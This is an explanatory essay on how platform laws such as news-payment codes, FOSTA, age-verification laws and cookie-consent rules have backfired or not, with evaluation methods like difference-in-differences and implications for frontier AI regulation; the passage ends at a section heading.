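# When technology platform rules backfire, and what predicts it for frontier AI

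## What counts as a rule backfiring?

In 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires Google and Meta to pay news publishers for their content. Google agreed to pay Canadian outlets $100 million. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked news in Canada instead (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal*).

Platforms are online services where other people supply the content, goods or advertisements, and the company running the service decides how users find them. Examples include Google Search, Facebook, app stores, marketplaces and video sites. Governments have written laws for platforms on payment for news, tracking, personal data and unlawful content, and researchers have measured the effects of several. Some of these laws harmed the people they were meant to help, while others did much of what lawmakers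 had promised, even though critics had confidently predicted they would fail.

Lawmakers are now writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They generate their own text and code, while platforms mostly distribute other people's, but lawmakers still apply lessons from platforms to AI, partly because some of the companies and many of the legislators are the same. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's government introduced an AI strategy, a bill to keep children under 16 off social media and a privacy bill in the last two weeks of Parliament's sitting in June 2026. Some lawmakers are also motivated by regret. At a US Senate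 hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had missed its moment on social media and should not miss this one. Opponents of AI rules cite the same history as a warning against regulation. Both sides need to know which platform laws backfired, but people use that word loosely.

### Three results that people mistake for a backfire

A rule backfires when it leaves its stated goal further from being met, or the group it was meant to help worse off, than if there had been no rule. A law that disappoints everyone who voted for it has not necessarily backfired, because the outcome may still be no worse than it would have been without the law.

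Some laws simply do nothing. In 2018 the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. One section made it a crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote prostitution, and gave people harmed by the worst violations two routes to money: restitution from a convicted defendant and a civil suit for damages. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked on both routes in GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the section, nobody had received restitution, and a court had dismissed the one civil claim. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and that older statutes worked well enough. As a way of compensating victims, then, the section had achieved nothing in almost three years. It had not taken compensation away from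 anyone either. (Its threat of prosecution may have had effects of its own, which is a separate matter.)

A side effect harms some goal other than the rule's own. About half of US states now require websites with substantial adult content to check their visitors' ages, to keep children out. Pornhub and many other sites responded by blocking everyone in many of those states (Ford, 2025, *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*). Adults lost access to material that is lawful for them. A legislator might or might not accept that loss if fewer children see the material. The blocking is evidence of a backfire only if children end up seeing more of the material, or worse material.

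A rule can cost taxpayers more than its sponsors expected without backfiring. The main appeal of Canada's approach was that technology companies would pay. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the government has largely given up on this, and that taxpayers are instead covering roughly $1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news in a single budget, including about half a billion in tax credits for journalism. That total is only a rough guide to the cost of the Online News Act, because it also covers streaming and the public broadcaster, and the government might well have spent some of it without any platform law. Even if the Act had caused all of this spending, it would not leave outlets that receive tax credits worse off, so the unexpected cost alone would not make the law a backfire.

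In a 1991 book, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to reform into perversity (the reform worsens the problem), futility (it has no effect on the problem) and jeopardy (it endangers something else of value). These correspond closely to backfire, doing nothing and side effect. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, revisited the book and found that people still make all three objections, often with no evidence. People also confuse the categories when they repeat a claim. Critics of seat-belt laws have long claimed that the laws cost lives because belted drivers take more risks, an idea named after the economist Sam Peltzman. Sunstein points out that Peltzman himself found futility, with the riskier driving offsetting the benefit of the belts. Sunstein accepts that some reforms do turn out perverse, but "it will backfire" is an attractive objection to any proposal,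 and people can easily make it before there are data to test it.

The general idea goes back further, to the American sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed five sources of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, an interest in the immediate result that makes people ignore other effects, values that demand an action regardless of its consequences, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. The first three matter most for platform law. Legislators rarely know what a product is worth to the firm that offers it, so they cannot tell when the firm would rather drop it than comply. Merton's main example of error was habit, the assumption that what worked last time will work again. Meta's 2021 news block in Australia was temporary, and anyone who therefore expected the same in Canada made this kind of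 error. Immediate interest matters because a government that sees newspapers closing has little patience for second-order effects.

Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen results are bad, and it would be equally wrong to assume that foreseen results are good. Meta had said before the Canadian bill became law that it would block news, so the block was foreseen, but that does not settle whether the law backfired.

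### Estimating what would have happened without the rule

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, which is called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. The crudest way is to compare before with after, assuming that nothing would have changed without the rule. In Canada, a research group was already collecting Facebook data when Meta began blocking news there in August 2023. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that engagement with news outlets' Facebook pages then fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

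Some of that decline might have happened anyway, because news was also losing ground on Facebook in places with no such law. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40 national news organisations in the United States and found that user reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, because Meta had changed its ranking system to show people less news. This figure can't be subtracted from the Canadian ones, since the studies measured different things over different periods. But a comparison of Canada in 2021 with Canada in 2024 would wrongly attribute to the law a good deal of the effect of Meta's own policy. The Canadian research provides stronger evidence than that comparison would, because the drop it recorded came soon after the block rather than gradually over three years.

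A better method is difference-in-differences. Researchers find a group that the rule did not cover, measure its change over the same period, and subtract that change from the change in the covered group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country adopts a news law and its neighbour does not:

| Average daily visits per outlet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
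| Country without it | 500 | 400 | −100 |

Suppose visits to a country's outlets fall from 1,000 to 850 after it passes a law, while visits to outlets in a neighbouring country without the law fall from 500 to 400. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 150 lost visits to the law. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbour's loss of 100, on the assumption that the first country's outlets would also have lost 100 visits without the law. This leaves a loss of 50 visits: (850 − 1,000) − (400 − 500) = −50. The law still looks like a backfire, because the outlets ended with 850 visits instead of the 900 expected without it.

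But the neighbour's outlets also lost 20% of their visits. If the first country's outlets would have lost the same share without the law, they would have ended at 800 visits. They ended at 850, so by this comparison the law worked and left them 50 visits better off.

The conclusion depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same number of visits or the same percentage, depending on the scale used. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that no test can prove this assumption, because nobody observes what would have happened to the covered group without the rule. Researchers can still assess how believable it is. Among other steps, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, recommends justifying the choice of scale, plotting how the two groups moved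 before the rule, and reporting how far the trends could diverge before the conclusion fails. In the invented case, a neighbour whose outlets also started at 1,000 visits would have removed the ambiguity between scales.

A platform rule may also affect the comparison group. Talaga and colleagues used 21 non-news pages, including restaurant chains and sports leagues, as their baseline. Reactions to those pages rose while reactions to news fell, which they took as proof that Meta had singled out news. That seems right, but a feed has limited room, so other posts filled the space that news lost. If some of that space went to the baseline pages, the gap between the two groups overstates what news lost.

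When no single neighbour makes a good comparison, researchers can use synthetic control, which combines several places into one comparison. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied it to California's tobacco programme in a well-known 2010 paper. The researcher weights places without the rule, say 50% of one state, 30% of another and 20% of a third, so that the blend closely tracks the covered place in the years before the rule. The blend then serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and any later gap between it and the covered place is the estimated effect. To see whether the gap could be chance, the researcher runs the same procedure on places that never had the rule and checks how often a gap as large appears.

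Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used this method on the age-verification laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* They found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, and searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. This is good evidence that many people went elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence of a backfire than it looks, because the laws are about children and Google search data do not reveal the searcher's age. If most of those who switched were adults, the laws may have protected children about as well as their sponsors hoped.

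### When two events happen at once

All these methods can fail when something else happens alongside the rule. Federal authorities seized Backpage, then the largest US website for buying and selling commercial sex, on 6 April 2018, and FOSTA became law on 11 April. Afterwards many platforms in that market moved overseas, buyers and sellers spread across smaller sites, and evidence became harder to gather. The FBI recorded in 2019 that it had become significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators. Its officials attributed this largely to the loss of a site they knew well and that generally responded to legal requests.

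An anti-trafficking law that made victims harder to find would clearly have backfired. It is unclear whether FOSTA did, because authorities seized Backpage before the law was in force and the site would have been shut down without it. GAO concluded that the changes in the market cannot be traced specifically to the seizure or to FOSTA.

More data would not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure. Difference-in-differences assumes that any other shock in the period affects both groups equally, but both events covered the whole United States in the same week, so no state had the law without the seizure. Comparing the United States with Canada would measure only their combined effect. It can help to look at an outcome that only one of the events could have affected, such as restitution under FOSTA's own section. That is why the finding that nobody had received any restitution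 is much firmer than any claim about where the market went.

### Which goal, and at what date

Even when a rule's effects are known exactly, whether it backfired depends on what its goal was. If Canada's goal was to get platforms to pay for news, Google's $100 million counts as a partial success. If it was to keep local news in front of readers, the Facebook figures count against the law. The outlets the law was meant to help may also disagree about whether it worked, since local outlets lost a larger share of their engagement than national ones, and an outlet that relied on Facebook for readers may value Google's money differently from one that did not. It is fairest to take the goal from the law's text or from what its sponsors said before it passed, because supporters and critics tend to remember afterwards whichever goal supports their view of the law.

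The date of the assessment matters as much. In November 2026, Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, said that the Online News Act and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (quoted by the media-policy blogger howardalaw in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). Meta was still blocking news links that month (Murray, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*, 2026), but there may be a deal. According to a Politico report relayed by The Canadian Press, Meta had offered to end the block and seek commercial agreements with publishers in return for an exemption from the Act, before wider trade talks collapsed in August. Unifor, a Canadian union, objected in a letter to Miller on 2 December (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). If the deal goes through, a 2028 study could find news back on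 Facebook and Meta paying some publishers. Researchers would then have to decide whether the law had finally worked or the government had abandoned it.

The counterfactual also changes over time. Meta stopped ranking news lower in January 2025, and Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to US news then rose. Without the block, Canadian outlets would probably have shared in that recovery. The block may therefore be harming them more now than it did in 2024, even though the law has not changed.

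Rules for frontier AI will be even harder to evaluate with these methods when they aim to prevent rare and severe events. Five years without a disaster would not show that such a law worked, because the same could quite possibly happen under a useless one. Researchers will have to judge the law by things they can count sooner, such as which models companies withdraw from a market, what incidents they report and where developers move, all of which measure progress toward the goal only indirectly.

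## What happened when laws made platforms pay for news?

Newspapers have lost much of their advertising to search engines and social networks, and many publishers want those companies to pay for the headlines and excerpts they display with links to articles. Economists describe two opposite effects of these links. Some readers learn enough from the headline and never visit the newspaper (the substitution effect). Others find an article, or a whole newspaper, that they would have missed (the market-expansion effect). If the second effect is larger, the links already earn publishers money, and a law that leads a platform to remove them will hurt the publishers lawmakers meant to help.

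Calzada and Gil (2016) describe an early case from Belgium in a draft of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* Courts ruled in 2006 and 2007 that Google News could not link to French- and German-language Belgian newspapers without their consent, and an appeals court agreed in 2011. Soon afterwards the publishers asked Google to put the links back.

### Germany: a right that publishers gave away

In March 2013 the German parliament gave publishers the right to charge search engines and news aggregators, such as Google News, for showing more than links and brief excerpts from their articles. Publishers had to negotiate the fees themselves.

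VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 publishers, sued Google in June 2014 for showing excerpts and preview images without paying. Google responded by limiting full previews, from 23 October, to publishers that gave permission and waived payment. VG Media's members refused, so their links appeared without excerpts or pictures, next to full previews of their competitors' stories.

Axel Springer, one of the consortium's leading members, refused for two weeks to give Google a free licence for four of its websites, including that of the newspaper *Die Welt*. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that the change had reduced traffic by nearly 40%, and traffic from Google News by almost 80%. On 5 November Springer and other members gave Google a free licence. The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) estimates that Springer's outlets lost 8% of their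 daily visits, and finds no significant loss across all the outlets that refused. Döpfner's 40% probably refers only to visits from Google's search results, which would explain most of the difference. He also had a reason to stress the damage, since he was using the episode to illustrate Google's market power.

Springer lost readers partly because its competitors had accepted Google's terms. If every German publisher had refused, none would have lost readers to a rival with better-looking links. But each publisher did better by accepting, whatever the others did, and the law allowed them to accept.

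The publishers gave the free licence only to Google. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, note that smaller German aggregators without the licence, such as GMX, Web.de and T-Online, cut back or closed their news services from August 2014. The law had almost no effect on publishers' income from Google, and it harmed competition with Google.

### Spain: a fee that publishers could not refuse

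Spain's 2014 law ruled out the German outcome by making the fee compulsory, so no publisher could undercut the others by offering Google free links. AEDE, an association of newspaper publishers, had lobbied for the fee. Another publishers' association opposed it, and the competition regulator wanted several parts of the law changed. On 11 December 2014 Google announced that it would close Google News in Spain, and it did so five days later. The service carried no advertising, and Google said it could not make money if it had to pay for links. Several small Spanish aggregators also closed.

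Calzada and Gil used difference-in-differences to compare daily visits to Spanish and French newspapers. They found that the closure cut visits to Spanish outlets by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets that had fewer visitors to begin with. They also found signs that advertising revenue fell.

The comparison with France made Spain's loss look larger than it was, because French readers rushed to news sites after gunmen attacked the Paris offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in the fourth week after the closure. In the 2016 draft, the basic estimate of the long-term loss was 17% to 20%. It fell to 11% when Calzada and Gil allowed for different long-term trends in the two countries.

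Athey and colleagues used browsing records from Spanish users of Microsoft products, so they did not need data from France. They matched each person who had used Google News with a non-user who read the same amounts and kinds of news *after* the closure. They assumed that both had the same tastes and attributed any difference in their reading before the closure to Google News. By this measure, the closure cut Google News users' total news reading by about 20% and their page views on publishers' own sites by 10%. Small publishers bore nearly all of the loss, while large publishers saw no significant change in overall traffic. Former Google News users read less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite newspapers had not covered well.

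Athey and colleagues' result is less similar to Calzada and Gil's than they suggest when they call the two almost identical in size. Athey and colleagues' 10% applies only to people who had used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's figure covers all visits to Spanish outlets. Unless nearly every reader used Google News, Calzada and Gil's estimate implies a much larger loss for the industry. The true figure may well lie below Calzada and Gil's range. Still, both studies found, using quite different methods, that publishers lost visits and that small ones lost the most.

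Of these four laws, Spain's backfired most clearly. Google News left the country, so publishers received no fee from it and lost some of the readers it used to send. The large newspapers that had favoured the fee probably lost least. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain allowed publishers to negotiate their own terms.

### When does a platform drop the links?

Let *v* be what news links earn a platform in a year, and let *p* be what a law makes it pay for them. The platform will drop the links when

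*p* > *v*

*v* includes only the revenue that the platform would lose without news, plus anything it would give up to avoid public anger or a harsher law. Publishers tend to point to all the advertising that a platform sells around news, but this overstates *v* because most users would look at something else if the news disappeared, and see advertisements there. Google News in Spain had no advertising revenue to lose, so even a small fee could exceed *v*.

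Suppose a social network earns $20 million a year from news links in some country, and publishers there earn $60 million a year from the visits those links bring. Parliament then requires the network to pay publishers $50 million a year if it carries the links. Keeping them would now lose the network $30 million a year, so it drops them. The publishers had hoped for $110 million in total, but instead they lose the $60 million they earned before the law.

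A payment of $15 million would have worked. The network would still have come out $5 million ahead by keeping the links, and the publishers would have had $75 million. Publishers gain from every increase in the payment up to $20 million, but just above that the network drops the links, and they lose both the payment and the $60 million the links bring them. That $60 million doesn't affect the network's choice. Parliament doesn't know where the limit is, and the network has an incentive to understate it.

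A search engine in the same country might earn $150 million from news, because people who can't find news there may take their other searches elsewhere, so it would pay the $50 million. The same law can therefore lead one platform to pay and another to stop carrying news, as Canada's later did.

### Australia: a threat that the government did not carry out

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let publishers bargain with platforms and, if talks failed, sent the dispute to an arbitrator who had to choose one side's final offer. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021, while the bill was still before parliament. It began restoring news within about ten days, after the government agreed to amendments.

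The code applied only to platforms the government designated, and the amendments required the government to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers, and the government designated neither. Gabrielle Gallant, a former political press secretary writing in Policy Options, reports that Australian outlets received the equivalent of almost C$190 million.

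In the example, the network could offer $15 million to publishers it chose and avoid an arbitrator who might award $50 million. The government did not need to know *v*, because the platforms could settle at a price below it. This option to settle probably explains much of Australia's early success, but it also gave the platforms a large say in who got paid.

The deals eventually expired, and Meta declined to renew its own after three years. By then it had been showing users less news, which suggests that it valued news less than in 2021. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news and owed nothing. The Australian government later called this a limitation of the code in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open*. Unlike in Spain, the outcome was a temporary success, because the code still gave publishers with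 deals several years of money they would probably not have received otherwise.

### Canada: one platform pays and the other leaves

Canada based its Online News Act on the Australian code, but Gallant points out an important difference. The Canadian law sets thresholds for which platforms it covers, so the government could not quietly leave Meta out in return for a few deals. A platform could get an exemption from arbitration only by showing the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, that its agreements with news businesses met the Act's requirements. Meta called the Act's premise "fundamentally flawed" and blocked news in August 2023. It may also have wanted to discourage other countries from passing similar laws, which could have added to the cost of agreeing to pay in Canada.

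Google kept linking to news in Canada. *Google Agrees to Pay Canadian Media for News* (Falls Church News-Press, 2023) reports that the government had wanted C$172 million a year. It settled for C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, and the CRTC exempted Google from the Act's bargaining rules for five years. The fixed sum meant that Google knew what it would pay, rather than having an arbitrator decide. Google had made a similar bargain in France in 2013, when it agreed to a €60 million fund for publishers and the government dropped its plan for a link fee.

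The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, has published several studies of Meta's block that measure different things.

*When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024), the earliest study, covers only Facebook, from June to December 2023. The falls of 85% for local outlets and 64% for national ones come from this study, which counted reactions, comments and shares. Almost half of local outlets stopped posting on Facebook within four months. Activity did not fall after the block in 589 political and local community groups that had regularly shared Canadian news. In the political groups, members posted screenshots of articles instead of links, which drew about as much total engagement as the links had before. Meta's *v* in Canada therefore seems to have been low, though group activity is only a rough stand-in for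 advertising revenue.

*Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024), published a year into the block, covers Instagram and other platforms as well as Facebook. Canadian outlets as a whole had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram (the earlier 85% was for local outlets on Facebook only). Gains on other platforms did not make up for this, and total engagement across social media fell by 43%. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had gone inactive there, though they had not necessarily closed. Parker and colleagues estimate that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day, and found no evidence that people looked for news elsewhere. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the block.

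### What replaced the news

Gallant argues that influencers and unverified claims have replaced news on Facebook and Instagram, making Canadians more vulnerable to extremism. The evidence is mixed. In the political groups the early study followed, the share of links leading to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% to 1.4% after the block. But the one-year study concluded that people were learning about politics on Meta's platforms from more biased and less factual material than before.

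*Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed*, a broader report published by the Media Ecosystem Observatory in June 2026, covers almost nine million posts by 856 Canadian news organisations between 2023 and 2025. News organisations' posts on X fell by 55%, and TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky only partly made up for the drop. Influencers' videos gave no source for their claims 76% of the time, compared with 31% for news accounts.

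The Online News Act did not cause all of this. X did not block news in Canada, so the decline there needs another explanation, and the video comparison covers YouTube and TikTok, where news organisations can still publish. The report is good evidence that Canadians now get worse-sourced information online, but much weaker evidence of how much the Act contributed.

### Who gained and who lost in Canada?

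Qualifying news outlets received money from Google. The Canadian Journalism Collective, the non-profit that distributes it, paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses in the first year, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the culture minister. The average was about C$209,000, but the amounts varied widely. The newspaper chain Postmedia recently received another C$10.2 million, about a tenth of what Google pays in a year, according to Mastracci's *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (2026). Legree's *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (2026) reports that the Collective also paid out C$60 million before checking applications, and that officials are now trying to recover some of it.

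The payments overstate what publishers gained, because some lost income from Meta. Before the Act, Meta paid selected Canadian news organisations for linked articles, according to howardalaw. Outlets that had never had a deal also lost visits, and therefore advertising revenue, because of the block. Geist reports that some recipients of Google's money told the CRTC's auditor they had earned more before news disappeared from social media.

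Local outlets that relied on Facebook and received little or nothing from Google almost certainly ended up worse off, as did readers who got their news on Facebook without looking for it. Meta avoided the payments and appears to have lost little by doing so. Google had to pay, but much less than the government had asked. The publishers most likely to have benefited are national outlets with large newsrooms and readers who come directly to their websites.

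It is harder to say whether publishers as a group gained, because that would require comparing each outlet's payment with the revenue it lost. The Observatory's studies measure engagement, which can't be reliably converted into dollars. According to the briefing note, the Act was meant to make platforms contribute to a sustainable news market. Google's C$100 million a year counts toward that goal, so Canada did not repeat Spain's outcome, but the Act backfired for local outlets that depended on Facebook.

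Digital Content Next (2026), an American publishers' association, rejects this way of judging the law, arguing that the block is evidence of Meta's retaliation and not of a flaw in the Act. Lawmakers still had to count the block among the Act's likely effects, because it was lawful and Meta had announced it in advance, though the association may be right about who deserves the blame. The association also rightly notes that Meta has not rushed to sign deals with publishers in the United States, which has no such law. Repealing the Act would therefore probably restore the links without bringing in much money.

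### Canada's talks with Meta

Rachel Curran, Meta's director of public policy in Canada, told Politico in November 2026 that the company hoped to restore news there by the end of the year through Canada's trade talks with the United States (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). American trade officials have listed the Online News Act as an irritant. The Canadian Press reports that Miller, the culture minister, has refused to discuss any talks with Meta, calling them confidential.

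Under the rumoured exemption, howardalaw writes, Meta would pay nothing for links but would seek licences to use Canadian news in its AI products. With *p* at zero, Meta would have no reason to keep blocking links. Publishers would recover what is left of their Facebook audience after more than three years, and Meta would again choose whom to pay. Google's exemption runs until 2029, when Google would have an obvious argument for the same terms. The Meta deal could therefore help local outlets soon but eventually lead to all outlets losing Google's payments.

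Unifor wants the government to reject any deal that brings in less than Google's C$100 million a year. In its letter, the union says 142 local outlets have closed in the past five years, though that period began before the Act. News Media Canada, the publishers' association, said in August that it saw "zero evidence" of the government moving away from the law (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift*). Members of Parliament on the heritage committee have recommended upholding the law in trade negotiations.

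Another group of broadcasters, made up of local television stations, is trying to enforce the Act as it stands by asking the CRTC to order Meta to bargain. The stations argue that their news has remained available on Facebook and Instagram. Some evidence supports this, since 36% of Canadian users in the one-year study said they still came across news or news links there. Meta says the Act does not apply to it. The CRTC published the application in February 2026 and had not ruled by late November.

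The 2026 budget extends the tax credit for journalists' wages to broadcasters and permanently doubles a fund for local reporting. Unlike Google's payments, this money does not depend on a platform's decision to stay.

### Australia's attempt to remove the gain from leaving

Australia took the opposite approach on 20 August 2026, when its parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive. The law covers search and social media companies with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. According to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026), the four companies owe 2.5% of that revenue whether or not they carry any news. They can reduce the charge, even to zero, by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar spent on a large publisher cancels $1.50 of the charge, and each dollar spent on a small or medium-sized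 one cancels $2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the total.

Suppose the invented social network has $1 billion in advertising revenue and faces a charge of $25 million. If it drops news and signs no deals, it still owes the $25 million and also loses the $20 million that links earn it. If it keeps the links and signs deals worth about $16.7 million with large publishers, it owes no charge (16.7 × 1.5 = 25). Deals worth $12.5 million with small publishers would also cancel the charge. Because removing links doesn't reduce the charge, the network will keep them as long as they earn it anything.

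The government also no longer has to estimate what news is worth to a platform, because the payment depends on advertising revenue, which the tax authorities can measure. If a company refuses to sign deals, the government collects the charge and distributes the money to news organisations.

AdNews reports in *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) that Meta calls the law a discriminatory tax with no credible connection to news. Meta argues that publishers post their articles for free because they benefit from the visits, and that the levy will leave journalism dependent on a government-run subsidy. The Spanish studies support the point about visits, but they do not show that publishers should receive nothing more, since both sides can benefit from a link and still disagree about how to divide the gains. Meta is right that the charge has little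 connection to its use of news, but this is deliberate, because a payment that depended on carrying news would again give Meta a reason to stop carrying it.

Publishers worry instead about a late change to the charge. The government raised the rate from 2.25% to 2.5% but applied it only to digital advertising revenue, rather than a company's broader Australian revenue. Critics quoted in AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* think this weakens the pressure to sign deals, and a smaller charge does make refusing cheaper.

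A company could still escape by leaving Australia, but the invented network would then give up $1 billion in revenue to avoid paying $25 million. Political pressure is a more realistic way out. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry group, calls the measure a coercive levy and says it raises concerns under Australia's trade obligations. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in 2025, and its news law is now part of trade talks as well. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*, the Australian law took effect on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. It is too early to know how much publishers will receive.

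## Did cookie-consent law give people control over tracking?

Spain's link fee drove Google News out of the country, but most websites responded to Europe's cookie rules by staying and putting up consent banners.

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in and to save the contents of their shopping baskets. Advertising companies use them to track people across sites. If one company places advertisements on both a newspaper's site and a shoe shop's, it can use its cookie to recognise the same browser on each and build a record of what the person using it reads and buys.

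### What the law requires

The main rule is Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive. The 2002 version required websites to explain their cookies and let people refuse them. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* (2026) reports that a 2009 amendment replaced this opt-out with an opt-in. A website now needs consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. This exempts login and shopping-basket cookies but not advertising cookies.

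Many sites treated continued browsing as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a stricter standard. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given by a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Soon after the GDPR took effect, 62% of popular European websites displayed a cookie notice, up from 46% in January 2018.

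### One banner, step by step

Suppose someone opens a newspaper's website for the first time. The newspaper has hired a consent management platform, a company such as OneTrust or Cookiebot that supplies ready-made banners. The newspaper chooses the settings, including which buttons appear on the first screen and which boxes start ticked. The platform's code checks the browser for an earlier answer, finds none and displays the banner. When the reader clicks, the code sends the answer to the advertising companies that bid for ad space on the page.

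The newspaper profits when a reader consents to tracking, because advertisers usually pay more for a reader they can identify. The advertising companies profit too. The consent platform works for the newspaper, so it has little reason to make refusing easier. The reader, who might want to refuse, has no part in designing the consent request.

A regulator can open the page, count the clicks it takes to refuse, and see which cookies arrive in the browser. Finding out what companies do with the data afterwards is much harder. *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy*, a paper from the digital rights network EDRi, adds that more tracking now runs through companies' own servers, where regulators have trouble testing whether companies respect a refusal.

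People who read a cookie-consent banner can check almost nothing. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined banners on popular British websites in September 2019. Among banners that listed the companies that might receive data, the median number of companies was 315. Where banners also described the companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about half an hour's reading. Someone who read it all would still not know whether the site obeyed their choice. Another study, summarised in the paper, found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor made a choice.

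### What happens when the design changes

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed each of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website one of several cookie banners. Position alone made a large difference, with 37.1% of visitors responding to a box in the bottom left corner but only 2.9% to a bar across the top.

Pre-ticked boxes had a larger effect on what people agreed to. One version listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with every box already ticked, and another left the optional boxes empty. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. The gap was similar in Cookiebot's records from 2,000 other websites, at 98.84% against 5.59%.

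The 0.16% mostly reflects people submitting whatever the banner shows them, so it doesn't prove that hardly anyone wants to be tracked. When Utz and colleagues gave visitors plain "accept" and "decline" buttons of equal prominence, more accepted than declined. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a banner said they did so because it annoyed them. Of the 94 who said what they thought declining would do, 28 expected it to shut them out of the website.

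Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of removing the "reject all" button from the first screen of a consent banner. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that displayed banners as they browsed. Removing the button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The volunteers were mostly students, recruited through a university mailing list and one researcher's contacts, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

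Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a much larger version with 563 American internet users. Their extension showed six banner designs at random, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Where it could, it passed each person's answer on to the real website, so the choices had consequences. These are the approximate results from the week of ordinary browsing:

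| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options on the first screen | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" behind an extra click | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" behind an extra click | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Hiding the reject button cut refusals by about two thirds, but consent rose by only about 5 percentage points (8 on the assigned websites), much less than Nouwens and colleagues had found. Changes in colour and order added at most about 4 points to acceptance.

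The last column of the table matters because about half of the participants (52.2%) believed that closing a banner meant refusing, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for these beliefs, Farronato and colleagues estimated that about 30% of choices were meant as refusals. So even with every option on the first screen, roughly half of the intended refusals would have failed on a site that tracks by default. Under the GDPR, closing a banner should not count as consent, but visitors can't easily check whether a site complies.

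Farronato and colleagues also found that people took 7.34 seconds on average to deal with the plain banner and visited 53 websites a week. If every site had a banner, each person would spend about six and a half minutes a week on them, worth roughly $4 at the average American wage. The researchers estimate that the best possible banner would be worth $0.60 a week to each user compared with current American practice. Letting people choose once, in the browser, would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner, even if users understood what closing the banner did. In the May 2026 version of the paper, the estimated gain from browser-level control is two and a half times the gain from banning manipulative designs, a smaller lead than the 2025 figures implied.

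The model behind these estimates ignores any effect that one person's data has on other people, and it values tracking by what users chose. Because most users accepted, the best design in the model counts closing the banner as acceptance, which the GDPR forbids. That result won't persuade anyone who thinks people underestimate the harm from tracking. The result on time is more robust because it holds whether or not people like tracking.

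### A valid yes without control

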